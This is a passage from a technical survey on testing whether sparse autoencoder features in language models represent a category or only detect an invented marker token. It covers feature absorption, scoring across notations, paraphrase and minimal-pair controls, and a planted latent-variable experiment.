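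The number of single-token features also depends on the SAE. By the same criteria, the LlamaScope SAEs have almost none. Cho and colleagues attribute this to a conversion step after training that changed the distribution of activations. A method based on the features' directions did find some. Larger dictionaries contain a higher share of single-token features, although the share grows more slowly than the dictionary.

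*Beyond Token Scale* uses a broader test that covers markup and fixed phrases. A language model judges ten strong activations of each feature, and the feature passes as semantic if at least six share a concept and no surface rule could explain them. This standard is sensible for ordinary text but too strict for text in notation A. A real category feature that is active at the end of each reported sentence would fail, because the rule "fires on [R]" would explain all ten examples.

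### Feature absorption

A dictionary can contain a general feature and still have a token feature that fires in its place on some cases. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes an example in an SAE for Gemma-2-2B. One feature looks like a detector for words that begin with S. It fires on most of them but not on "short", even though the model can spell the word and a simple classifier trained on the activations recognises its first letter. Another feature fires on "short" and its variants instead.

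On "short", the second feature also supplies the "starts with S" signal that the main feature supplies elsewhere. Its direction is only about a fifth as well aligned with the classifier's "starts with S" direction as the main feature's, but it fires about five times as strongly on "short" as the main feature does elsewhere, so it adds a similar amount of that direction. When the model was prompted for the first letter of "short", removing this feature affected how strongly the model favored S far more than removing any other. After the study took the "starts with S" component out of the feature's direction, removing the feature no longer had a significant effect. Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption, because the specific feature has absorbed part of the general one. They found it in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and changing the size or sparsity didn't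 eliminate it.

They reproduced the effect in a small artificial setting with four known features that had perpendicular directions. One feature was present in 25% of the inputs and the other three in 5% each. When all four occurred independently, the SAE recovered them perfectly. They then made one of the rarer features occur only when the common one was present. The SAE feature for the common one stopped firing whenever the rarer one was present, and the SAE feature for the rarer one reconstructed both directions.

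The earlier loss calculation shows why. Suppose that at "[R]" the tag has a direction of strength 4 and the category a perpendicular direction of strength 3, with $\lambda = 1$. Two separate features reduce the loss by 12.25 and 6.25, or 18.5 together. A single feature along the sum of the two directions has strength $\sqrt{16+9} = 5$ and reduces the loss by $(5-0.5)^2 = 20.25$. The merged feature therefore gives a lower loss, even though the category has a single direction of its own. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *C2R* that the ordinary penalty favors merging in general. They show that TopK does too, because the merged feature takes up one of the $K$ places where separate features would take two.

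The effect on an invented marker depends on whether the SAE's training data also includes reported events without the tag. If every reported sentence carries "[R]", nothing in training favors separating the tag from the category, and the merged feature would combine the two. In untagged text, a category signal of strength 3 would have a component of 1.8 along the merged direction, and whether the feature fired would depend on its threshold.

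If some reported sentences lack the tag, the SAE can learn a feature for "reported" from those, but absorption may then stop it from firing at "[R]". The feature would fire on "Apparently the bridge fell" and not on "The bridge fell [R]", a pattern that none of the four readings in the earlier table predicts. A researcher who searched for features on tagged text would miss it and find the tag feature, which would look like an exact-token detector from its activity even though its direction contained part of the category. Testing when a feature fires can't reveal this, so one also has to examine the direction it writes.

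Absorption differs from the mechanism in the theory of reasoning features. Absorption requires one feature to occur only when another does, while the theory's mechanism requires content that varies over many directions. Both could affect the same tagged corpus.

Researchers can measure absorption if they have an independent way to detect the general property. The absorption test in *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for comparing SAEs, again uses first letters. It looks for words whose first letter a classifier identifies correctly from the activations, but which the main features for that letter do not fully capture and other features compensate for. The same procedure could work for "reported", but researchers would have to train the classifier on text without tags. Otherwise it might detect the tag itself, and the tag feature would appear to cover the category perfectly.

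Several modified SAEs aim to reduce absorption. Jin and colleagues add a penalty, computed over a whole batch of activations, that discourages dividing one concept among features with similar directions. They report less absorption without worse reconstruction. In their comparison, the Matryoshka SAE, which trains nested dictionaries, reconstructs less accurately, and OrtSAE, which pushes features' directions apart, doesn't address the splitting of a concept into narrower features.

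Their guarantee requires the general feature to occur often enough without the specific one, as it did in 88.1% of the 4,555 pairs they checked. In a corpus where every reported sentence has a tag, the general feature never occurs alone. By their derivation, the added penalty would then favour merging the tag with the category. The remedy therefore depends on the SAE's training data containing reported events without the marker.

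### How often the marker appears

The training loss is an average over tokens, so a feature's value depends on both how often it is useful and how much it lowers the loss each time. Suppose that 1,000 tokens of training text contain 50 tags and two uses of "apparently", and that a feature for either would lower the loss by 12.25 per occurrence. The total reduction would be 612.5 for the tag feature and 24.5 for the "apparently" feature. If the dictionary is too small for every useful feature, the tag feature is more likely to be learned. The running example is extreme because a corpus of sentences like "The bridge fell [R]" would have a tag for every three words.

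According to Dooms and Wilhelm, short sequences of tokens dominate the training data, and the most common can appear over a million times as often as an arbitrary one. The SAE they studied reconstructed common tokens more accurately than rare ones. Common tokens tended to have their own features, while rarer ones shared a feature with tokens of similar meaning. A frequent "[R]" would therefore probably get its own feature, while a rare one might share a feature with "[W]" or "[sic]", which would then detect bracketed tags.

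More frequent tokens aren't always more likely to have their own features. In layer 0 of GPT-2 Small, Cho and colleagues found that 66.5% of single-token features belonged to words ranked between 1,000th and 10,000th in frequency, against 26.7% of other features. Only 5.7% of single-token features belonged to the 1,000 most common tokens. They attribute this to the model handling very common words, such as "of", mainly through context. A frequent invented tag could probably still get its own feature, because it has one use and doesn't depend on context as "of" does.

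The total number of tags matters less for absorption than the share of reported sentences that carry one. In the artificial setting of Chanin and colleagues, the rarer feature was present in only a fifth of the common feature's occurrences, and absorption still took place. Adding untagged text to the SAE's training data favors learning a separate category feature, but it may not make that feature fire at the tag. A study of invented markers should therefore report how often the tag occurs per token and how often the category occurs without it. None of these experiments varied the frequency of an invented marker. A direct test would train several SAEs on one language model with different shares of tagged text, and record the share, if any, at which a feature appears that fires on reported events both with and without the tag.

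## Writing the same distinction in several notations

Since a single notation can't separate the marker from the category, one remedy is to write the category in two or more notations that share no tokens and look for a single feature that responds to it in all of them. In the running example, that feature would be active on reported sentences whether they end in "[R]" or have "-tu" on the verb, and inactive on the witnessed versions of the same sentences.

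### Building the test sentences

The test sentences should differ only in their markers. One way to achieve this is to take a neutral sentence, such as "The bridge fell in the storm", and write it four times, with "[R]", "[W]", "-tu" and "-ka". Every topic then occurs equally often with every marker, so a feature for bridges or storms can't pass for a feature for reports. The wording has to be neutral because "I watched the bridge fall [R]" would contradict itself. (This applies only to the test sentences, since the language model has to learn the category from less neutral text.)

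Unbalanced topics can also make a good feature look bad. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, found that several plural features in the small model Pythia-70m divided the nouns by meaning. One was most active on words for people ("women", "workers", "farmers") and another mainly on words for objects ("lamps", "trucks"). If all the sentences in notation A were about people and all those in notation B were about objects, each of these features would seem to belong to one notation.

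The notations can also put their markers in different positions. In "The bridge fell in the storm", notation A puts its tag at the end and notation B puts its suffix three words earlier. A study that recorded activations only at the last token would measure the tag in A, but in B it would measure whatever the model had carried forward from the suffix. Taking the highest activation anywhere in the sentence avoids this. Another option is to add the same neutral words after every version and measure there, which is a harder test because the model has to retain information about the category after the marker has passed.

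### Scoring the weakest notation

A convenient measure is the AUC (for "area under the curve"). It is the probability that a randomly chosen reported sentence activates the feature more strongly than a randomly chosen witnessed one, with ties counting as half. If $f_R$ and $f_W$ are the feature's highest activations in two such sentences, both in notation $n$, then

$$\mathrm{AUC}_n = P(f_R > f_W) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(f_R = f_W)$$

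A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none. The feature's overall score is its lowest AUC across the notations:

$$S = \min_n \mathrm{AUC}_n$$

In an example with invented numbers, a feature reaches 5, 4, 4 and 3 on four reported sentences in notation A, and 1, 0, 0 and 0 on their witnessed versions. Every reported sentence scores higher than every witnessed one, so the AUC is 1. In notation B, the feature reaches 2, 0, 0 and 0 on the reported sentences and stays at zero on the witnessed ones. The reported sentence scores higher in 4 of the 16 pairs and ties in 12, so the AUC is (4 + 6)/16 = 0.625. That is also the overall score. Pooling the sentences from both notations would have given 0.79 and hidden most of the problem.

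The next table, also invented, compares four simple features:

| The feature fires on | AUC in A | AUC in B | Mean | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "[R]" only | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| every bracketed tag | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| "[R]" and "-ka" | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| "[R]" and four in five cases of "-tu" | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

The feature for "[R]" and "-ka" separates the two values perfectly in each notation, but in opposite directions. A researcher therefore has to decide in advance which value should produce the higher activation. Solinsky and Pakhomov kept features with a Cliff's delta (2 × AUC − 1) above 0.7 or below −0.7, which correspond to AUCs above 0.85 or below 0.15. Accepting both signs makes sense for a first search within one notation, but not for comparing notations.

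The AUC does not measure the size of the activations. A feature that reaches 10 on "[R]" and 0.1 on "-tu" has an AUC of 1 in both notations if it does not activate on the witnessed sentences. A study should therefore report average activations as well.

In a large dictionary, some features will also separate the two kinds of sentence by chance. With four sentences of each kind, a feature with random activations and no ties would reach an AUC of 1 in one notation with probability 1/70, and in both with probability 1/4,900, so about three features in a dictionary of 16,384 would do so in both. Real features are mostly at zero, which makes these chance matches rarer, but it is still safer to use many more sentences and to choose features on one half and score them on the other.

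### Tokens that the notations share

Notations that look different can still share tokens, so the researcher has to tokenize every test sentence and compare the results. A shared token is most harmful when it occurs with only one value of the category. If one notation used "[R]" and "[W]" and another used "(R)" and "(W)", a detector for the letter R could score 1 in both. Shared brackets are less harmful because they occur with both values and can't separate them, unless the tokenizer merges a bracket with the letter beside it.

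Suffixes cause a different problem, because tokenizers split words by frequency, not grammar. Solinsky and Pakhomov point out that "goes" is one token in Pythia-70m's vocabulary. "Uphold" is also one token, but "upholds" is split into "up" and "holds", so the ending has no token of its own in either verb. They needed verbs whose singular and plural forms were both single tokens, and 367 pairs remained after this and some other filters.

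An invented suffix could split just as unevenly. Suppose "-tu" is a separate token on 80% of the verbs and merges with the end of the verb on the rest. A feature that detects only the separate token would fire on 80% of the reported sentences and none of the witnessed ones. Its AUC would be 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, as in the last row of the table. The same score could come from a category feature that misses a few sentences. Scoring the two groups of verbs separately would give an AUC of 1 for the verbs with a separate token and 0.5 for the others. A category feature should score about equally well on both groups, provided the model has learned to recognise the suffix in both forms.

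### Features that list the markers

Even a feature with a lowest score of 1 may be only a marker-value reader, which in effect follows a list of the trained markers. Additional notations make the list longer but can't rule it out if the SAE's training text contains them all. (Ruling it out takes a notation that is absent from training.)

The SAE is unlikely to learn such a list by itself. Suppose that the activations at "[R]" and "-tu" have perpendicular directions of strength 4, and that the sparsity coefficient $\lambda$ is 1, as in the earlier examples. A separate feature for each marker lowers the loss by 12.25 whenever the marker occurs. A single feature halfway between the two directions captures a strength of only 2.83 and lowers the loss by $(2.83 - 0.5)^2 \approx 5.4$. Training therefore favors two separate features unless the dictionary is short of space.

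If a single feature fires on both "[R]" and "-tu" but on neither "[W]" nor "-ka", the language model probably represents something the first two markers share. The feature cannot be a detector for one tag, but it may not represent the idea of a report, because the model could treat the two markers as interchangeable symbols that follow similar sentences.

### One sentence in two alphabets

Serbian is close to a natural experiment in notation because it is written in both Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and a fixed mapping converts one into the other without changing a word. Karne (2026), in *One Language, Two Scripts*, compared 30 Serbian sentences in both alphabets, using Gemma 3 models of five sizes. Overlap was measured with the Jaccard index, which is the number of SAE features active at the last token of both texts divided by the number active at the last token of at least one. The index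 averaged 0.58 for the same sentence in the two alphabets and 0.28 for unrelated sentences.

According to the study, the two alphabets share no tokens. The last token is presumably a full stop in most cases, though, which would be the same in both. Unrelated sentences also share the full stop, so it can't explain the gap between 0.58 and 0.28, but it shows how easily a design like this can include a shared token by accident.

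Overlap between sets of features doesn't tell us whether any one feature follows its content from one alphabet to the other. A larger study by the same author, Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested this with 300 sentences and Gemma-3-27B. The average overlap between the alphabets was higher here, at 0.73. Karne then took features that fired on both an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase of it, kept those whose labels described content, and counted how often they failed to fire on other versions of the same sentence:

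| Layer | English paraphrase | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

The selection favours English because it required each feature to fire on the English original, but the two Serbian columns are directly comparable. At layer 16 the features missed both Serbian alphabets about equally often, but by layer 53 they missed Cyrillic 1.35 times as often as Latin. One feature labelled "Olympic athletes" fired on a sentence about a Polish skier in English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian, but not in Cyrillic-script Serbian. A feature can therefore usually follow content across notations but still be unreliable in one of them.

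This is encouraging for the idea that a feature can be independent of notation, but the task was easier than the one in the running example. A sentence about a skier contains many clues to its subject in either alphabet, whereas the only clue to the category of "The bridge fell [R]" is the marker, because the rest of the sentence is the same in the witnessed version.

### When the SAE splits what the model shares

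A low score doesn't always mean the language model treats the notations separately. The SAE may have learned a separate feature for each notation, even though the model represents the category the same way in both.

Feature absorption could lead the SAE to learn a separate feature for each notation. In the earlier example, merging the tag and the category into one feature gave a lower loss than keeping them separate. The same applies to the suffix "-tu" in notation B if it is as strong as the tag. Two merged features, "[R] plus reported" and "-tu plus reported", then give a lower loss than separate features for the tag, the suffix and the category, and use two dictionary entries instead of three. Adding a second notation to the SAE's training text therefore doesn't guarantee a shared feature, even when the model has a shared direction.

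Studies of transliteration offer indirect evidence that something like this may happen. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) compares text in a language's native script with the same text in Latin letters. In Llama-3.2-1B, the SAE features associated with a language overlapped little between the two versions at any layer. *Scripts Through Time* (2026), a survey, reports other experiments in which language models encoded concepts identically in native and romanised text. If both findings held for the same model, the SAE would be using different features for concepts the model encodes identically. But the findings come from separate studies, and features associated with a particular language are the ones most likely to depend on its script. Karne adds that models rarely encounter romanised text, so romanising a text changes how natural it is as well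 as its script.

To check for this without the SAE, one can train a classifier on the model's activations to separate "[R]" from "[W]" sentences, then apply it unchanged to sentences marked "-tu" and "-ka". If it separates those too, but no single SAE feature separates both pairs, the model has a representation common to both notations and the SAE has split it across features. If the classifier fails on the second pair, the model may never have connected the two notations.

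### Grammar in many languages

Natural languages provide a larger set of notations for the same grammatical categories. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* covers 23 languages and two models: Llama-3-8B, trained mostly on English text, and Aya-23-8B, built for those 23 languages. For each language and grammatical category, the study trained a classifier on middle-layer activations, summed over all the tokens of a sentence so that the position of an ending wouldn't matter. It then estimated how much each SAE feature influenced the classifier's output and kept the 32 most influential.

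For some categories, the lists for different languages overlapped by up to 50%. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender. Judging from the study's list, these languages include Arabic, Greek, Hebrew, Hindi and Russian, which use five different scripts, so a shared ending can't explain that feature. A shared ending could explain other features, because the study counts a feature as multilingual if it appears on the lists of as few as two languages. Spanish and Portuguese both form plurals with "-s", and a feature for that ending would qualify.

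The ablation mentioned earlier suggests that the most widely shared features matter most. Removing all the multilingual features from Llama-3-8B reduced the classifiers' average performance to 61%, and removing only the most multilingual quarter reduced it to 64%. This is good evidence that the same features carry grammatical information in many languages, but the ablation tested what a classifier can read from the activations, not what the model does with them.

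The study also found that the features for different categories overlapped by 13.9% on average, but those for masculine gender and singular number overlapped by 40.6%, probably because a single word form often expresses both. Invented notations could have the same problem if, say, every reported sentence were also in the past tense.

Language-specific features can exist alongside shared grammatical ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* identified 540 features of Llama 3.2 1B, out of about two million, that each belong to a single language. To be selected, a feature had to be active on more than 10% of the tokens and in at least 98% of the examples in its language, and less than half as often in any other. A feature that meets these conditions indicates which language the text is in. Its counterpart in the running example would be active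 throughout text in notation A, with both "[R]" and "[W]", so its AUC would be near 0.5.

In the study, features specific to one language were mostly in the middle and late layers, while those shared by nine or more of the 15 languages were mostly in the early and middle ones. Karne found that the gap between alphabets grows with depth. Together, these findings suggest that a test at a single late layer could miss a feature common to several notations.

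Some English plurals don't end in "-s". Solinsky and Pakhomov found a feature for plural people whose strongest tokens included "men", "women" and "children" as well as regular plurals such as "workers". All of these are single tokens, so the feature can't depend on a separate token for "-s". A list of top tokens is weaker evidence than separate scores for regular and irregular plurals would be, however. Another feature raised the probability of plural verbs in general, including French "sont", Portuguese "são" and Italian "hanno" as well as English "are" and "have". In the larger models Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-8b, one feature for grammatical number was dominant across all three kinds of sentence tested, so the division by meaning may depend partly on model size.

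### From languages to invented markers

The design also works for invented markers, in some ways better than for natural languages. Natural languages share names, loanwords and endings, and their grammatical categories match only roughly, but an experimenter can choose markers with no tokens in common and put each one on exactly the same sentences.

The expectation of success doesn't carry over from languages to invented notations. Models are trained on enormous amounts of text about subjects that languages share, yet features become less reliable as a language gets rarer. English accounts for roughly 40–45% of pages in a large public web crawl, Russian for 6–7% and Serbian for less than 0.3%, and Karne's miss rates rise from English to Russian to Serbian. Karne calls this consistent with an effect of training data, not proof of one. An invented notation would probably be much rarer than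 Serbian, and the model would have no basis for connecting "[R]" with "-tu" unless they appeared in similar contexts, for instance after "according to the police". A low score would then be better evidence about the training text than about whether such a feature is possible.

A closer precedent is an experiment by Schäfer and colleagues, which *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* cites. They trained small models on English and a duplicate of English with its own tokens. When data were scarce, the models did better in both languages with an unequal mixture than with an equal one. The duplicate copied a whole language, so every sentence held evidence of the correspondence, and the result concerns the models' performance, not their SAE features. Still, it suggests training the language model mostly on one notation, with a smaller amount of the other.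 But the SAE's training text should probably contain both equally, since a dictionary of limited size will favour the more frequent marker.

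## Paraphrases that keep the meaning and drop the marker

A feature may respond to every notation in its training text and still detect only markers. One way to test this is to remove the markers and express the category in ordinary English. "I am told the bridge fell" and "According to the radio, the bridge fell" both report the event second-hand, without a tag, suffix or symbol. A category feature should activate on both but not on "I watched the bridge fall", while a feature that detects only markers should not activate on any of the three.

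### Cue words

Each paraphrase must still express the category, so it replaces the marker with other words. A feature for verbs of speech would fire on "I am told", and a feature for broadcasting would fire on "According to the radio", although neither feature represents reported events. A test with only one or two phrasings therefore replaces one marker with another.

As with notations, the researcher should score each cue separately. Suppose half the reported sentences in a test contain "told" and none of the witnessed ones do. A feature that fires only on "told" has a pooled AUC of 0.75, but its lowest score across cues is 0.5.

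The paraphrases should also use different kinds of cues. A writer can signal a report with a verb ("they say"), an adverb ("reportedly"), a named source or a quotation, or can leave the reader to infer the source from context, as in "My sister rang from the harbour. The bridge was gone." The witnessed counterpart could be "My sister and I reached the harbour. The bridge was gone." The second sentence is the same in both, so a feature that activates differently on it must depend on the sentence before.

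Even a good score can mislead if sentences with "according to" often ended in "[R]" in the language model's training text. A feature that predicts the tag would then fire at the end of "According to the radio, the bridge fell". To rule this out, some paraphrases need cues that never occurred near a tag in training.

### Rewriting whole passages

*Beyond Token Scale* applied a paraphrase control to five relations found in reasoning: causal mechanism, planning, backtracking, conditional assumption and induction. Backtracking, for instance, means revising an earlier choice after an obstacle or new information, whether or not the text says "wait". For each relation, a language model wrote 500 passages of roughly 280 to 420 words, of which 400 were used to choose features and 100 were kept for testing.

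For each relation, the study chose from each SAE the feature whose firing rate on that relation most exceeded its rate on the other relations and on ordinary text. It then set a cutoff that at most 5% of 208 ordinary documents exceeded. With the feature and cutoff fixed, it tested them on the two kinds of rewritten passage. Cue-free passages keep the relation without its cue words, while cue-only passages drop the relation but keep some of the words that had activated features.

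The five SAEs used the same layer of Qwen3.5-9B-Base, the same billion tokens of text and dictionaries of 65,536 features. Two of them, BatchTopK and Temporal, reconstruct the activation at each token, and Temporal also encourages neighbouring tokens to have similar codes. The other three first average the activations over a chunk of 32 to 512 tokens. Mean-Chunk reconstructs that average, Cross-Chunk predicts the average of a neighbouring chunk, and Joint-Chunk does both.

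On the original passages, Temporal detected the relations most often. On the cue-free backtracking passages, however, both token-level SAEs detected fewer than 5%, while Mean-Chunk detected 66%. The paper also combines the two rewritten versions in a generalisation score, which averages the detection rate on cue-free passages, $R$, with the rejection rate on cue-only ones. If $F$ is the rate of false detections on cue-only passages, then

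$$G = \frac{R + (1 - F)}{2}, \qquad R - F = 2G - 1$$

A feature that never fires, always fires or fires at random has an expected score of 50%. Below that, it fires more often on the cues without the relation than on the relation without the cues. The table gives the averages over the five relations, with the last column calculated from the formula:

| SAE | Generalisation, $G$ | $R - F$, in percentage points |
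|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 46.6% | −6.8 |
| Temporal | 25.9% | −48.2 |
| Joint-Chunk, three settings | 59.2–64.0% | +18.4 to +28.0 |

Temporal's features looked best on ordinary passages but were by far the worst in this table. A high detection rate on text that contains the usual cues is therefore poor evidence that a feature responds to the relation.

The comparison between SAEs is less secure, because the words kept in the cue-only passages and left out of the cue-free ones came from the BatchTopK and Temporal features. The chunk-level features were never tested with the words that activate them most, so they may have weaknesses that this design missed. Scoring also affects the comparison, because a token-level feature counts as detecting a relation if it exceeds its cutoff at any token in the document, while a chunk-level feature has only a few chunks in which to exceed its cutoff. When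 the study averaged BatchTopK's features over 128-token chunks and reset the cutoffs, detection of the original backtracking passages fell by 31 points and rejection of the cue-only ones rose by 24. For Temporal, no rate changed by more than five points.

Averaging over chunks may do little to suppress an invented marker. A single "wait" contributes little to an average over 128 tokens, but a tag that recurs every few words, as in a run of sentences like "The bridge fell [R]", would remain prominent. Training to predict a neighbouring chunk could even encourage a tag feature, since chunks full of "[R]" would often be next to each other. Chunk-level features trained on tagged text would need the same paraphrase control as other features.

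### What a minimal pair holds fixed

A minimal pair is two sentences that differ in one small respect. They share a topic, a length and most of their words, and are much easier to check than a rewritten passage. In *LinguaLens*, Jing, Yao and colleagues (2025) built 50 such pairs for each of 145 linguistic phenomena, 99 in English and 46 in Chinese, and used them to search SAEs for all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B. One sentence in each pair contains the phenomenon. The other, called the counterfactual, removes it with the smallest possible edit and is supposed to keep the meaning.

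They scored each feature by two conditional probabilities, counting it as "on" if it reached its median activation in the corpus:

$$\mathrm{PS} = P(\text{on with the phenomenon} \mid \text{off without it})$$

$$\mathrm{PN} = P(\text{off without the phenomenon} \mid \text{on with it})$$

The feature representation confidence (FRC) is the harmonic mean of PS and PN, $2\,\mathrm{PS}\,\mathrm{PN}/(\mathrm{PS}+\mathrm{PN})$. Suppose a feature is on in 40 of the 50 sentences with the phenomenon, and also in the counterfactuals of 10 of those 40. It is off in the other 40 counterfactuals and on in the paired sentences for 30 of them, so PS is 30/40, or 0.75. PN is also 0.75, because the feature is off in the counterfactuals of 30 of the 40 sentences where it is on. The FRC is therefore 0.75. In the study, the average FRC of the selected features ranged from 0.64 for Chinese morphology to 0.86 for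 Chinese syntax.

An exact-token detector for "[R]" would have a perfect FRC of 1 on pairs like "The bridge fell [R]" and "The bridge fell". The edit removes the form, so the score can't distinguish a feature for the form from a feature for what it means. One of the study's pairs changes "My grandmother was a nurse" to "My grandmother worked as a nurse". The meaning stays nearly the same, but the linking verb "was" disappears, so a feature for that use of "be" should switch off. This is the right test for a claim about grammatical form. A paraphrase control would use the same kind of pair to check that a feature for meaning, such as someone's occupation, stays on in both sentences.

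Jing and colleagues also tested three features on constructions that resemble the target. The past-tense feature was active in all 80 past-tense sentences and in none of the 80 sentences for each of the endings "-er", "-ing", "-less" and "-ness". The feature is therefore not a general detector of word endings, but it could be detecting either past tense or just "-ed". The dataset's separate set of pairs for irregular past forms could help distinguish the two.

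To calculate their other measure, the feature intervention confidence (FIC), they set a feature's activation to 10 or to 0 during text generation and asked GPT-4o whether the phenomenon had become more or less prominent. They then compared the success rates with those for randomly chosen features. The FIC is the harmonic mean of the two normalised effects. On a scale of 0 to 100, it was 46.9 for politeness but only 8.3 for past tense and 6.9 for similes. Switching off the simile features worked less often than switching off random ones (48% against 52%). The simile score is still positive because the formula replaces a negative effect with half its absolute size, so a larger effect in the wrong direction would raise the score. The evidence that these features affect the output is thus much weaker than the evidence that they fire in the expected sentences.

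A category without a fixed marker makes a harder test. Hardy and Padó (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*, looked for features that respond to ungrammatical sentences. They used BLiMP, a collection of English minimal pairs in which only one sentence is grammatical. The errors differ across its 13 phenomena, so a feature that responded to errors in all 13 could hardly be a detector for one token.

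They tested GPT-2 small, three Gemma-3 models and two Qwen3.5 models. For each phenomenon, they ranked features by how much more active they were in the ungrammatical sentences, and then removed the top candidates together. If those features represent the violation, removing them should:

- make the ungrammatical sentences more likely than removing random features does;
- leave the grammatical sentences almost unchanged;
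- favour the ungrammatical sentences over the grammatical ones.

Depending on the model, 6 to 13 phenomena met the first condition in at least one layer. Only one phenomenon, in GPT-2 small, met all three conditions with statistical significance, and no feature was common to all 13. The problem with subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 was typical: removing the features raised the log-likelihood of ungrammatical sentences by 0.26 and that of grammatical ones by 0.23, so the features seem to affect how likely a sentence is in general.

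The third condition may be too strict. Hardy and Padó's formula compares the two sentences' likelihoods after the removal, not how much each one changed. For agreement between determiners and nouns ("this book", not "this books"), the removal raised the log-likelihood of the ungrammatical sentences by 0.19 and that of the grammatical ones by 0.05, but the phenomenon failed the third condition because the grammatical sentences remained more likely. It also failed the second condition, so a different formula for the third wouldn't have changed the result.

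A minimal pair removes almost every surface cue except the one it edits. If one sentence has "[R]" and the other has "[W]", that cue is the marker itself. Ordinary English allows subtler pairs. In "I heard the bridge fall", the speaker heard it happen, while in "I heard the bridge fell", the speaker is passing on news. Both sentences contain "heard", so a detector for that word can't separate them. A detector for "fell" could, so the test also needs a witnessed sentence with "fell", such as "The bridge fell as I watched", and a reported one with "fall", such as "They say they saw the bridge fall". A surface cue stops being informative only when it occurs equally often in witnessed and reported sentences across the whole set.

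### A hidden variable with no marker

Another approach is to leave the marker out of the training text from the start. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) had Gemma-2-2B write ordinary documents while a hidden variable with eight states influenced its choice of words. Each state was tied to the direction of one SAE feature, and Jerpelea steered the model by adding the current state's direction to its activations as it generated each token. The eight directions were nearly perpendicular and unrelated in content, and their features didn't fire together in natural text.

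The states form a ring. At each token, the variable keeps its state with probability 0.95 and otherwise moves to one of the two neighbouring states, so each visit to a state lasts about 20 tokens on average. The corpus has 400,000 documents of 256 tokens. The experimenter knows the state at every token because the procedure sets it, but the text contains no explicit label for it.

Jerpelea then trained a new model with 110 million parameters on the text alone and tested whether a linear readout of its activations could recover the state. The readout was right for 57.7% of tokens, compared with 12.5% for guessing. An ideal observer that knew the original model and the rules of the ring reached 76.2%. For a control model trained on text that could jump between any two of the same eight states, the readout reached 52%. Most of the accuracy therefore came from recognising the states, and only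 a little from their order.

The model learned something about the order of the states. When Jerpelea averaged the model's activations for each state, the eight averages formed a ring, but the ring could have come from the preceding text, because the previous state is always a neighbour of the current one. Jerpelea removed that influence by averaging only over the part of each document before the first change of state, and the ring was no longer visible in the two main directions of variation. A search for a circular pattern still found one that explained 38% of the variance between the averages. The true order fitted better than any of the other 2,519 possible orders, whereas in the control models its fit was unremarkable.

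This design avoids the token artifact because no single token identifies the category. The paper estimates that each token carries about 0.05 to 0.1 nats (units of information) of evidence about the state. Identifying one of eight equally likely states takes $\ln 8 \approx 2.08$ nats, or roughly 20 to 40 tokens. By contrast, one reliable "[R]" token is enough to identify the value of a two-valued category.

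Word cues don't disappear entirely, since steering works by making some words more likely. The steering directions come from features of natural language, and a control model trained on unsteered text could guess the state somewhat better than chance. Jerpelea describes the evidence about the ring as correlational. The experiment used linear readouts, so it can't show whether an SAE would give the states features of their own.

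An extension could answer that question for invented markers by training an SAE on the new model's activations, adding a visible tag for the state to half of the documents, and checking whether the same feature follows the state in both halves. The untagged half would take the place of paraphrases, because the planted states have no meaning that a person could reword.

### When the feature stays silent

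If a feature doesn't fire on paraphrases, the evidence is stronger when the paraphrases are more numerous and varied. If it fires on none of 60 independent paraphrases, the 95% upper limit on its true firing rate is about 3/60, or 5%. The limit would be higher for 60 sentences built from the same three cues, because they are far from independent.

A well-supported silence still has several possible causes, which predict different results:

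| Cause | Model expects "[R]" after reported paraphrases | A classifier on the activations separates the paraphrases | The feature fires at another token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag detector in a model that links tag and meaning | yes | yes | no |
| Model never linked tag and meaning | no | possibly | no |
| Signal at another position | yes | yes | yes |

The model's expectation is easy to measure without an SAE. One compares the probabilities of the two tags after a reported paraphrase $r$ and a witnessed one $w$:

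$$\Delta = \ln\frac{P(\text{[R]} \mid r)}{P(\text{[W]} \mid r)} - \ln\frac{P(\text{[R]} \mid w)}{P(\text{[W]} \mid w)}$$

If the model gives "[R]" a probability of 0.6 and "[W]" 0.2 after "According to the radio, the bridge fell", and the reverse after "I watched the bridge fall", then $\Delta = \ln 3 + \ln 3 \approx 2.2$. A model that hasn't linked the tags to the meaning would have a $\Delta$ near zero. The paraphrases again need cues that never appeared with the tags in training, because otherwise memorized phrases could produce a high $\Delta$.

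The classifier's entry in the second row is only "possibly" because the model may have learned the difference between hearsay and eyewitness accounts from ordinary English without applying it to the tags. Training the classifier on some cues and testing it on others reduces the chance that it is only detecting the word "told".

Like notations, paraphrases signal the category at different points, such as before the event in "I am told the bridge fell" and after it in "The bridge fell, or so they say". The researcher should therefore record the feature at every token. Averaging over the sentence, as in the ranking that Hardy and Padó used, can hide a brief response. A feature that reaches 4 at one token of a 20-token sentence and is 0 at the others would average only 0.2. Taking the maximum, as in the comparison of notations, avoids this problem, but longer sentences have more chances to produce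 a high value, so the reported and witnessed versions should be about the same length.

If the model links the tag to its meaning but the tag feature does not activate at any position, the cause may be absorption, where another feature represents the category in untagged text. The researcher can look for that other feature by repeating the search on the paraphrases, then check whether the tag feature's direction has a clear component along the classifier's "reported" direction.

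## Lexical controls: the marker's tokens without the category

A lexical control is the reverse of the paraphrase control. It keeps the marker's tokens in text where the category is absent. If a feature labelled "reported events" fires on "Press the key labelled [R]", which contains no reported event, the label is too broad.

### Forms of the control

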